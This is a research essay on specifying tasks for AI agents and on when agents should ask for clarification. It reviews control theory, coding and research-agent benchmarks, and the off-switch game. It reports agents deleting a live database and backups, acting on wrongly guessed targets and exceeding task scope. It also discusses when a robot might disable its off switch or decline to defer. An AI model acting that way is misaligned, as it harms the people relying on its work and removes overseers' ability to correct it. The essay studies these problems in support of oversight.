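Real choices are rarely independent, because an agent that misunderstands the purpose will probably get several of them wrong together. In the extreme case, all 20 choices depend on whether the agent understands one thing, and it gets everything right in 95% of runs instead of 36%. This is a good reason to state the purpose before listing details. If the owner writes that she wants protection against a breakdown at her present source, the agent can infer that a trader is acceptable only if it buys elsewhere, and that an independent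 source is worth paying a little more for.

The average also doesn't show which choices the agent guesses badly. Suppose it gets 17 of the 20 right 99.9% of the time because they depend on common knowledge. The other three depend on private facts about the company, and it gets each of those right only 70% of the time. Its average is still about 95%, and it gets all 20 right in only 34% of runs. But the owner no longer has to settle 18 choices. Settling those three raises the chance of getting all 20 right to 98%.

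She has to find the three, which is hard because facts she lives with every day seem too obvious to mention. One test is to ask what a competent stranger would get wrong. The stranger would know that food packaging must be clean and that companies prefer low prices, but not that two deliveries had failed to arrive. Even this test will miss some choices, and she will discover those only after the agent has made them wrongly.

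### Saying it beforehand or correcting on the way

W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control, worked out how many different responses a controller needs to keep an outcome steady. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents the answer as a game between two players, D for disturbances and R for the regulator. D picks a row of a table, and R sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, which R tries to keep the same every time.

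Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. If R always picks the same column, the nine rows produce nine different outcomes. If R uses all three columns, the number can fall to three but no lower, because each column contains any given outcome only once. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* states the general rule:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(O) is the variety of outcomes that remains. Each is the logarithm of a number of possibilities, so subtracting V(R) from V(D) corresponds to dividing nine by three.

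A person can get better results by writing a strategy in advance, with a response for each circumstance, than by telling the agent to do the same thing in all of them. The strategy works as well as correcting the agent along the way, but only if she has thought of every circumstance and the agent recognizes which one has come up.

A person can still steer under this law, despite having far fewer responses than the world has surprises. Ashby also considers a third party, who decides which outcome R should aim for. If R can deal with every disturbance, the third party has complete control over the outcome without dealing with any herself. This is the best case for delegating work to an agent. The agent has to handle broken websites, missing prices and sellers who don't reply. The owner only has to convey the target, although the argument about contracts suggests that this is hard enough.

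Ashby acknowledged that his law does not rest on experiment, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss options. Many of those options arise when the law's condition that no outcome repeats in a column of the table does not hold. If the surroundings turn many disturbances into the same harmless outcome, the regulator needs fewer responses, and Ashby's extended version of the law allows for this. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by doing only two things, moving about at random more or moving less.

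Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell protects it from all kinds of blows, with a fencer who wears no armour and must watch the opponent closely. A rule that only the owner can place orders is like the shell, because it blocks every mistaken order, even if nobody foresaw or noticed the mistake. Most of what can go wrong with a recommendation has to be caught by watching closely, as the fencer does.

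How much does watching add? Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved an upper limit:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- X is the state of the system before the controller acts.
- H is *entropy*, the uncertainty about a state. Its unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.
- ΔH(closed) is the fall in entropy when the controller observes the system and then acts on what it has learned, which engineers call closed-loop control.
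- ΔH(open) is the largest fall in entropy that the available actions can achieve without any observation, which is open-loop control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, specify that this means the largest fall from any starting probabilities.
- C is the controller's choice of action.
- I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between the state and that choice, or how many bits about X the controller has gained.

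Each bit that the controller learns can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed blindly.

In the simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A controller that can't see the state achieves nothing, because both states remain equally likely whichever action it takes. A controller that can see the state gains one bit of information and can always bring the system to 0. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gains only about 0.53 bits, and the system ends in the wrong state one time in ten. The controller would need no information if it had a third action that set the system to 0 from either state.

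Wiener had made a similar point about people with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because they can't sense what position their bodies are in. The owner of the bottle factory likewise had all the power he needed but lacked perhaps one bit of information.

The bound is easy to over-interpret when the controller is a person and the system is an agent's work. An agent that recommends the same useless trader every time produces an outcome with no entropy, so less uncertainty does not guarantee success. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite to control and add that control requires more. The bound also gives only the most that control can reduce uncertainty, and a person may fall short of it by learning a great deal from a draft and then failing to act on it. It covers a single act of control, as *Open Problems on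 Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes, while a steering loop repeats. Later work has extended the analysis to more general measures of cost, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), but there is no agreed way to measure a person's intent in bits.

The bound also doesn't limit how valuable a bit can be. The answer to "Does this trader buy from our present factory?" carries at most one bit, but it determines whether the recommendation is any use. A long progress report could contain thousands of bits without helping the owner correct the work. The model also has a single controller that knows its aim, whereas here the agent knows about the suppliers and the owner knows why she wants a supplier.

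Given these limits, the owner should state before the work starts what she already knows and the agent is unlikely to guess, especially where a mistake would be quick or irreversible. She can't take back a letter to a manufacturer, so a ban on contacting suppliers belongs in the specification. Anything she will only recognise when she sees it can wait for a draft, as long as she checks the draft before the agent has built much on it. Wiener's condition and the speed limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy both suggest that the faster the work moves between her checks, the more she has to get right beforehand.

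### Is a complete specification the work itself?

Some programmers argue that careful specification saves no labour, because a description precise enough to leave the agent no choices would already be the program. Gabriella Gonzalez makes this case in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all. Her main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for coordinating coding agents, which developers are supposed to be able to rebuild from a plain-language specification. She found that the specification lists database fields, gives formulas for how long to wait before retrying a failed task, and in places contains code.

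Even this level of detail wasn't enough. Gonzalez asked the coding agent Claude Code to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after she prompted Claude to fix them, it still made no progress on a test task that asked only for an empty code repository. She also points to YAML, a common data format with an extremely detailed specification and a set of tests. Most programs that read YAML still don't fully conform to the specification. She warns that if specifications kept growing to prevent such failures, they would end up like the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which was as large as the empire it depicted.

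Her argument is convincing against anyone who promises a complete specification with little effort, but describing a result sometimes takes less work than producing it. The request "find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051" makes clear what counts as success without including any of the work of finding 83 and 97. Similarly, the owner can write "the boxes must come from a different factory" in seconds, though the agent may need hours to trace where each seller gets its boxes.

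Software like Symphony is a harder case because so much of it consists of small decisions about how it should behave. Yet the specification is, by Gonzalez's own figure, one-sixth the size of the program that OpenAI supplies with it. Length is only a rough measure of how many decisions a text contains, but a specification that short must leave many of them to the agent. Most of these don't need to be specified. For example, if the person would be equally happy with any name for a variable, the agent can't choose a wrong one. The specification has to cover only the choices where she has a preference that the agent would probably miss.

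Her failed build is limited evidence because it was one attempt in one language in early 2026. It also doesn't show whether the agent guessed wrongly where the specification left something out or made mistakes where the specification was clear. More detail would help only in the first case. The YAML programs suggest that mistakes despite a clear specification are common too, since their developers had both the details and the tests.

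Gonzalez's argument is strongest for people who haven't worked out what they want. An agent can do little for someone whose thoughts are confused, and she regards writing a specification as a way to think critically about a project before the urge to start takes over. But people also find out what they want by looking at attempts to do the work. The owner of the tea company might have spent another hour on her request without mentioning the factory, then thought of it within seconds of seeing a familiar address on the trader's invoice.

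## What experiments show about the quality of a specification

With that extra hour, the owner could have improved her request in three ways. She could have made it longer, for instance by describing the company and its teas. She could have given it more structure, with headings for the goal, the inputs and the output. Or she could have been more explicit about *obligations*, meaning what must always be true of the result, what the agent must never do, and how it should handle awkward cases. The sentence "the boxes must come from a different factory" states an obligation but adds hardly any length and no structure.

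The experimental evidence is strongest for explicitness. Structure by itself has made little difference, and extra length often costs money without improving the result.

### Seventy-two people and 33 hidden tests

The clearest comparison comes from *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), in which 72 people wrote programs with the help of ChatGPT. All had taken courses on software requirements in the previous five years. Each worked on one of two small Python tasks. One program had to suggest start times for a meeting, given the day's calendar and the meeting's length. The other had to decide whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. Both descriptions left out rules that a working program would need. The calendar task, for example, mentioned "typical working hours" but gave no times.

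A third of the participants could start prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a fuller template, which also covered *invariants* (conditions that must hold every time the program runs), forbidden behaviour, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid answers. The researchers then ran each program against 33 tests that the participants had not seen.

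Programs written without a specification failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 tests. Those written with the light template failed 19.7, or 9% fewer, and those written with the fuller template failed 11.4, or 47% fewer. The table shows the share of each type of test that the programs failed.

| Type of failure | No specification | Light template | Fuller template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an invariant | 93% | 85% | 31% |
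| Leaving out a constraint | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Relying on an unsupported assumption | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Mishandling an edge case | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Choosing wrongly between valid answers | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Most participants wrote something under the light template's heading for constraints, but their programs still left out constraints nearly as often as programs written without a specification. People can easily fill in a general heading by restating the task, but the question "What must never happen?" is harder to answer without thinking of something new.

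The experiment can't separate the effects of individual headings, because the fuller template included them all together. Onagh and Nayebi report that the odds of passing a test were 2.8 times as high when a specification listed functional requirements, and 2.6 times as high when it contained invariants or prohibitions. Comparing everyone who used the fuller template with everyone who used the light one also gives a figure of 2.8.

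A more important uncertainty for steering is why the fuller template helped. It may have helped because the model received the obligations, or because writing them down made the participants think. More prompting does not explain the benefit, since adjusting for the number and length of prompts changed the result little. Users of the fuller template put 60% of what they had specified into their prompts, compared with 45% for users of the light template. Among everyone who used a template, those who carried over more had fewer failures (14.1 against 19.5), but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Users of the fuller template were cautious about their programs, while participants who had written nothing overrated theirs, which suggests that the writing itself changed people's thinking. If much of the benefit came from thinking, people who let an agent draft the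 specification, as participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues hoped to, would lose part of it.

After the first version, every participant received a new requirement, such as that Friday meetings could no longer start after 15:00. The researchers counted *regressions*, meaning tests that a program passed before the change and failed after it. Only eight of the 72 programs had any: two written without a specification, two with the light template and four with the fuller one. The published averages imply nine regressions in total for the two light-template programs and four for the four fuller-template programs. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that explicit obligations make regressions shallower, meaning that an affected program fails fewer tests. The fuller template did better than the light one on this measure, but the two affected programs written without a specification also had only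 about one regression each. Eight affected programs are too few to establish a pattern either way.

The main result has limits too. The participants used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Even with the fuller template, programs failed a third of the tests on average, and only one of the 72 passed them all. The fuller template also asked about the kinds of rules the tests checked, which probably helped the people who had it.

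The effect is less certain than the averages suggest. In a direct comparison, a difference this large between the three groups would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001). A model that adjusts for the task estimates that the fuller template roughly halves the expected failures, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7% reduction to a 76% reduction. That result is significant on its own (p = 0.029) but not after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.205). The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that explicit obligations help, but much less reason to expect them to halve failures.

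### Vague instructions and plausible guesses

Today's agents could perhaps infer many of the rules that GPT-4o missed. But inference doesn't help when only the person has the missing information, or when several readings of the instruction are equally reasonable.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in releasing software and keeping it running, where a wrong action can do lasting damage. It cites a 2026 case in which an agent reportedly working on a company's staging system (a separate copy for trying out changes) deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

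Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Each has its basis in a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The researchers prepared 32 versions of the instruction for each family, 2,208 in all, by varying three things:

- *Intent clarity* is how plainly the instruction states the action, in four steps.
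- *Target certainty* is how exactly it identifies the thing to act on, also in four steps. The clearest version gives a full and unique name, while a vague one might mention only "the old one" when several things fit.
- *Blast radius* has two levels: a contained system, or a shared one where a mistake affects other people and can't be undone.

The environment and the correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than the task required.

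The researchers ran five combinations of a model and the software around it, all without approval prompts. The agents crossed at least one of these two boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. The range was 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, including those in which they took no action.

An unclear target did the most harm. When the instruction named the target in full, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest target, this fell to 8.6%, and agents acted on the wrong thing in 75.1% of those runs. Vagueness about the intended action had a smaller effect, reducing correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted about as often when a mistake could affect shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when its effects would be contained (65.5%).

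Ji and colleagues conclude that vagueness makes agents guess more than it makes them fail. For example, an agent built on the model DeepSeek V4 acted in 82.9% of runs when it had the target's full name and in 81.3% when it had only the vaguest description. With the vague description, it could delete a branch just as well but didn't know which one the person meant, so it picked a plausible one. Anyone who checks only that a branch is gone will count both kinds of run as successes. The conclusion fits the other combinations of agent and model less well, because three of them acted in only about 48% of runs and often stopped to ask a question instead.

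These rates come from an artificial setting in which nobody could step in, and from models that are no longer among the strongest. But even a much better model can't determine which of three branches is "the old one" if the instruction fits all three. Naming the target is therefore an easy safeguard, though an incomplete one. Even when the instruction fully named the target, agents did more than the task required in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. The risk was greatest on systems such as traffic routing and alerts, where a change aimed at one item can affect everything that shares the same controls.

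Newer models behave similarly when a prohibition is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks. They blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints, and compared the results with fully specified runs. Unclear goals reduced the share of tasks the agents finished by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context mostly made runs more expensive, since agents used far more text on average without succeeding more often. Unclear constraints reduced the share of finished tasks by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept within the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

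The experiment's design partly explains the size of that last fall, since an agent can't knowingly obey a rule it has never seen, and the researchers supplied tools that would break the hidden rules. The difference between goals and constraints is more informative. A person will often notice a missing goal because the work is unfinished, but when a prohibition is missing, the agent finishes the work and the result shows no sign of the problem.

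### When more instructions don't help

Leaving things out of a prompt is risky, but adding detail can raise the cost. The scientists whom Passi and Singh observed argued about how much to include when they designed tests for agents. A *minimal prompt* gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A *maximal prompt* added intermediate steps, file conventions, background, and ready-made functions for reading the data. In one small experiment, the lead researcher expected the minimal prompt to produce more output, because the agent would have to explore. Instead, the agent used more text with the maximal prompt, and so cost more, but it did "a little worse" with the minimal one.

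That is one informal comparison without published figures. The team's supervisor also had a more widely applicable worry, that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test and leave the agent only to assemble it. A scientist who just wants the analysis done wouldn't mind that, but someone would still have to work out the solution first.

Software teams routinely give coding agents lengthy standing instructions, often in a project file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agents read before they start a task. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, 88.7% of projects have rules about the code and 79.3% have rules about the agent's own behaviour. About half tell the agent to verify its work before declaring it done.

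In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. With the developers' files, the agents' success rate rose by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and their costs rose by up to 19%. When the agents wrote the files themselves, their success rate fell slightly, which could also be chance, and costs rose by 20% to 23%. The length of a file had no significant effect.

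The agents acted on what the files said. When the file mentioned the software tool uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise. They also read more files and ran more tests. But much of the files' content was general description, which did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. And in the 138 tasks from the smaller projects, the agents already had a detailed description of the behaviour the tests would check, averaging about 200 words. The experiment therefore shows that background adds little to a task that is already clear. It doesn't test what happens when the file contains a necessary fact that the task description lacks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping only requirements that an agent could not find elsewhere, such as an unusual convention.

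Later studies mostly agree. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no improvement in correctness across three Python projects, but could not rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files did reduce unnecessary test runs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which compares several coding agents, cites other evaluations in which such files improved success or saved time. The files differ so much that some could easily help and others get in the way, even if the average effect is near zero.

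The wording of a rule can affect compliance a good deal, even when the obligation stays the same. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested a trivial rule that required agents to put a certain comment in every Python function they added or changed. It worded the rule in four styles and tried each on 86 tasks. Depending on the style, Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. The structure of the instruction file seems to matter less. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found that structure had no detectable effect on compliance.

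*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of code that agents had contributed to real projects, found a sharp split between rules that agents followed consistently and rules they practically never followed. Finding out early which rules an agent doesn't follow is useful, because some of them can become automatic checks outside the model. In one test cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, such checks raised compliance to 88.3%, from 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

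Adding rules also makes an agent less likely to obey all of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules at once. The rules covered things like the number of paragraphs, the closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and none with 80. No model exceeded 2% with 80 rules. Compliance fell sharply whether the rules were presented as plain text, prose, tables or lists with headings, and no layout was reliably better than the others.

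Some of this decline occurs because small chances of error compound, as they do with open choices. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in a long list as in a short one, it would have written perfect essays about 77% of the time with 40 rules. It did so only 24% of the time, so longer lists also made it worse at following individual rules. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the decline to the growing difficulty of satisfying conflicting instructions, such as a word limit and a demand for detail, as the list gets longer.

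An essay that must satisfy 80 rules at once is an unusual task, and most agents can handle rules one at a time and go back to check their work. But instructions from real applications have caused trouble too. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 test built from such instructions, in which even the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of them. Adding an unimportant rule therefore makes an agent less likely to follow the important ones. If the tea company's owner doesn't much care about the file format, she would do better to omit it and keep the sentence about the factory in a short list.

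### From code to research and strategy

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where a test can show whether the result follows a rule. Research reports and business analyses rarely come with such tests, so the effects of a poor specification are harder to notice and measure.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the literature and write long reports with citations. They first collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers who used such an agent. In 176 cases, a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer and added something missing from the first version. Of those first versions, 45% lacked the scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, with some lacking more than one. The researchers apparently needed to see an answer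 before they could ask the right question.

The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. For example, in a question about drugs and the risk of bleeding in the brain, they changed "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "pain relievers". They gave both versions to three agents, including one built on GPT-5.4, and had another model score the answers against what the full question asked for. Answers to the vaguer questions met the original need significantly less well. But for the two agents whose citations the team could check, the sources supported the claims about as well as they did with the full questions. When they searched, the agents also relied less on the user's words and more on what they had learned in training.

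This closely resembles the guessing in UnderSpecBench. The agent fills the gap with a plausible assumption and then does competent work on a slightly different question. A reader who checks the citations will find them sound, and may take that as evidence that the report answers her question.

Two less detailed results are consistent with this. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, tested GPT-5 on prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average. The cuts removed details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders judged GPT-5's work to be worse, mainly because the model struggled to work out the context. *LHAW* (2026) analysed failures on 33 long workplace tasks. When agents lacked information about the expected output, they produced work that was correct under some interpretation of the task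 but did not fully meet the user's needs. When they lacked context, they made systematically wrong assumptions.

Agents doing business tasks will therefore probably fill gaps in a specification with plausible guesses, as they do in code, and stating an obligation should remove the need to guess. The size of the benefit may be quite different, because business aims usually involve trade-offs, while a programmer can often state an invariant exactly, such as that two meetings must never overlap. The owner wants an independent supplier, but not at any price, and she may not know how much independence is worth to her until she sees what it costs.

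The evidence applies even less directly to strategy. None of these experiments asked an agent whether a company should want a second supplier at all, and no hidden test could settle that question. For strategic work, it is probably most useful to write down the purpose and the findings that would change the person's mind. This is an inference from the results on code and research, and none of the studies described here tested it.

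### One brief, rewritten

Suppose the tea company's owner had begun with "Find us a good backup supplier for our boxes," a brief even vaguer than her original request. A more explicit version might read as follows.

> **Purpose:** Our only box supplier missed two deliveries before Christmas. We want a second source in place before next winter, so that a breakdown at one factory can't stop our shipments. **Limits:** The boxes must be food-safe and cost no more than 40 cents each, including delivery. The supplier must be able to deliver 10,000 a month. If several firms qualify, choose the most dependable, even if it isn't the cheapest. **Prohibitions:** Don't contact suppliers or place orders. Don't recommend a firm that gets its boxes from the factory named on the attached invoice, even if the firm is a trader with a different name. **Test of success:** For each firm you recommend, name the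 factory that makes the boxes and show me where you found this. If you can't find out, list the firm as unconfirmed. If no firm qualifies, tell me instead of picking the nearest match.

The labels mainly help the owner, because an empty one would remind her that she has forgotten something. The agent gets more from the sentences under them. The invoice identifies the factory, so the agent doesn't have to guess which one she means. The ban on contacting suppliers guards against a mistake she couldn't detect from the recommendation. The rule about dependability keeps the agent from favouring the cheapest firm just for its price.

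The last paragraph gives her something to check. The agent must name each firm's factory, say that it couldn't find out, or make up an answer. She can compare any name it gives with her invoice in a few seconds, and if she also checks the source, she has a fair chance of catching a made-up answer.

The brief contains about ten rules, few enough for a good model to keep track of, and writing it took some thought but not much typing. It still leaves choices open, such as whether the owner would count two separate factories as independent if they buy their cardboard from the same mill, which the brief doesn't specify. The agent could decide that for itself or stop and ask her.

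## When an agent should stop and ask

An agent seeks *clarification* when it asks for information about a person's intent to settle an open choice, such as whether the tea company's owner counts two factories that share a mill as independent. An approval prompt comes later, when the agent has already chosen an action and the person can only allow or block it. If the agent asks "May I send this email to the factory?" and the owner just blocks the email, the agent still doesn't know whether she objects to the factory, the wording or any contact at all. "Do you mind if factories find out who is buying?" is a request for clarification, and her answer applies to every later email too.

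An agent *refuses* when it declines some or all of the work, for example because the owner has told it to forge a quotation. It asks for clarification so that it can continue the work. An agent therefore shouldn't answer an unclear request with "I can't do that" if one sentence from the owner would let it continue.

### Weighing a question against a guess

An agent should ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the cost of interrupting:

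pL > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if the guess is wrong, and c is the loss from asking, including the time the person needs to get back to what she was doing. The table shows the rule applied to three open choices in the search for boxes, using invented figures.

| Open choice | Chance of a wrong guess | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Ask? |
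|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do factories that share a mill count as independent? | 20% | $200 | $40 | $5 | Yes |
| Should the price table be a spreadsheet or a document? | 30% | $2 | $0.60 | $5 | No |
| Would she mind a price-comparison site seeing her invoice? | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | $5 | Yes |

Although the agent is surest about the invoice, asking about it is the most valuable of the three questions because nobody can undo a leak. The agents in UnderSpecBench acted about as often when a mistake could affect shared systems as when it couldn't, so they did not weigh the stakes this way.

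The simple rule assumes that the person answers correctly. If she answers wrongly with probability q and the agent follows her answer, asking reduces the expected loss by only (p − q)L. With a 10% chance of a wrong answer, the question about the mill would save $20 instead of $40, which is still more than the $5 of her time it would take. If she were wrong as often as the agent, asking would save nothing.

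The agent can also look for the answer in her purchase records, which takes some computing time but doesn't interrupt anyone. Because much of the burden of a question is the interruption, three questions in one message are only slightly more trouble than one.

A more serious problem is that the agent estimates p itself. An agent that is wrong but certain it is right will calculate an expected loss of zero and continue without asking.

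### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent that wants the best for a person does better by leaving a decision to her. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The robot doesn't know U, which may be negative. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, who then gets U.
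- It can propose the action and wait. The human either allows it and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.
- It can switch itself off, which gives the human 0.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a human who knows the value will allow the good action and block the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting because the human has information it lacks.

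The general formula for this gain is:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

E is the expected value, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

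The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and also if the human makes mistakes. The last column shows the smaller gain when the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, human never errs | Value of waiting, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
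| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Suppose a robot can either act or wait for a human's decision, and the good and bad outcomes are equally large. Waiting is better exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 95% confident therefore serves a human better by ignoring her if she is wrong more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

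Their own model of human error is more realistic, since their human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure of the action's value and her choices track that value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the overrides were random.

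A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants defers more but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. A robot that is too certain has less reason to accept correction from an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

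The game is a limited guide for actual agents, partly because it ignores the time a person spends answering a question. At 95% confidence, waiting for a perfect human gains only 0.5, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption lowers the payoff by 1. The human can also only allow or block the action, so her decision is closer to an approval than a clarification. This probably understates the value of asking, because a good answer can point to a third option better than either.

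The human must also know enough to judge the proposal. If the agent asked the tea company's owner whether it could recommend the trader, she would probably say yes, unless the agent also told her which factory makes the boxes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, the robot can learn about U only from the human. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs and then decide for itself.

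The most important practical objection is that the robot's deference depends on its motives and doubts. The model assumes that the robot aims to serve the human, and even then the robot gains by waiting only if it recognises that it might be wrong. An agent that has a different aim or is confidently mistaken may have no reason to defer. Experiments are needed to show whether today's agents have well-founded doubts.

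Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the idea to a series of decisions. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can change or stop an action only if the agent asks while she is overseeing. They prove that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting at some step, the switch can't leave the person worse off. First, the interaction must be a *Markov potential game*, in which a single shared function changes by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. Second, the part of the person's value outside that function must not fall when the agent asks less. Giving the agent and the person identical rewards is the easiest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the guarantee almost automatic, since anything that benefits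 one benefits the other. Designers would have to build such rewards into the system. A language model played the person in the researchers' test on realistic tool-use tasks, so the test doesn't establish how people would behave.

### A hundred freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent can recover by asking, using 100 tasks based on real software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each original job had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the job post and the messages between client and freelancer, and two reviewers with industry experience cross-checked the tasks.

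The agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. It can question a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements but answers only what the agent asks. A supervising model checks each reply before the agent sees it. The agent can ask any number of questions, but only before it starts to build. It passes a task only if the finished program passes every acceptance test.

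The researchers ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions:

| Model | No client contact | After asking questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions made far more difference than most of the changes to written instructions in the previous experiments. Still, it closed only 62% of Luna's gap between no contact and complete requirements, and 52% of Flash's. Even with every requirement, both models failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so missing information does not explain all of their failures.

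The nine models' pass rates after asking ranged from 39% to 67%. GPT-6 Astra did best at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. The order of the leaders is uncertain because, with 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from 58% to 76%. The researchers didn't run these stronger models with complete requirements, so it is unclear how many of their failures better questions would have prevented.

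The gap remains partly because agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents could work out only some of the others from the files.

Another reason is that an agent can misunderstand the answer it receives. To measure this, Li and colleagues continued each conversation in two runs, one in which the agent built the software and one in which it answered questions about the requirements, 512 in all. They kept the runs separate so that the questions couldn't give the builder any hints. Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the agents explained it wrongly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases and incompletely in another 2.4% to 14.9%. Astra got 3.2% wrong and left 2.4% incomplete, while Luna got 3.0% wrong and left 14.9% incomplete.

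These rates are low for a single requirement, but they compound across requirements, as they do across open choices. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding each of a task's five or so requirements, it would misunderstand at least one in about 23% of tasks.

Agents also failed to implement some requirements they had explained correctly. In one task, Luna said that its program should report an error if the historical data was malformed and return an empty result if the history was valid but empty. But the program converted the data to a list before checking it, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty history, so it reported no error. Asking the client more questions would not have prevented this mistake.

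The pass rates may be higher than agents would achieve with real clients, because the simulated client was always available, knew every requirement and had its replies checked. But a real client might volunteer something the agent hadn't thought to ask about. The researchers also excluded jobs such as design work, where results are hard to judge with tests and clients' wishes are hardest to put into words.

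### Which gaps agents notice

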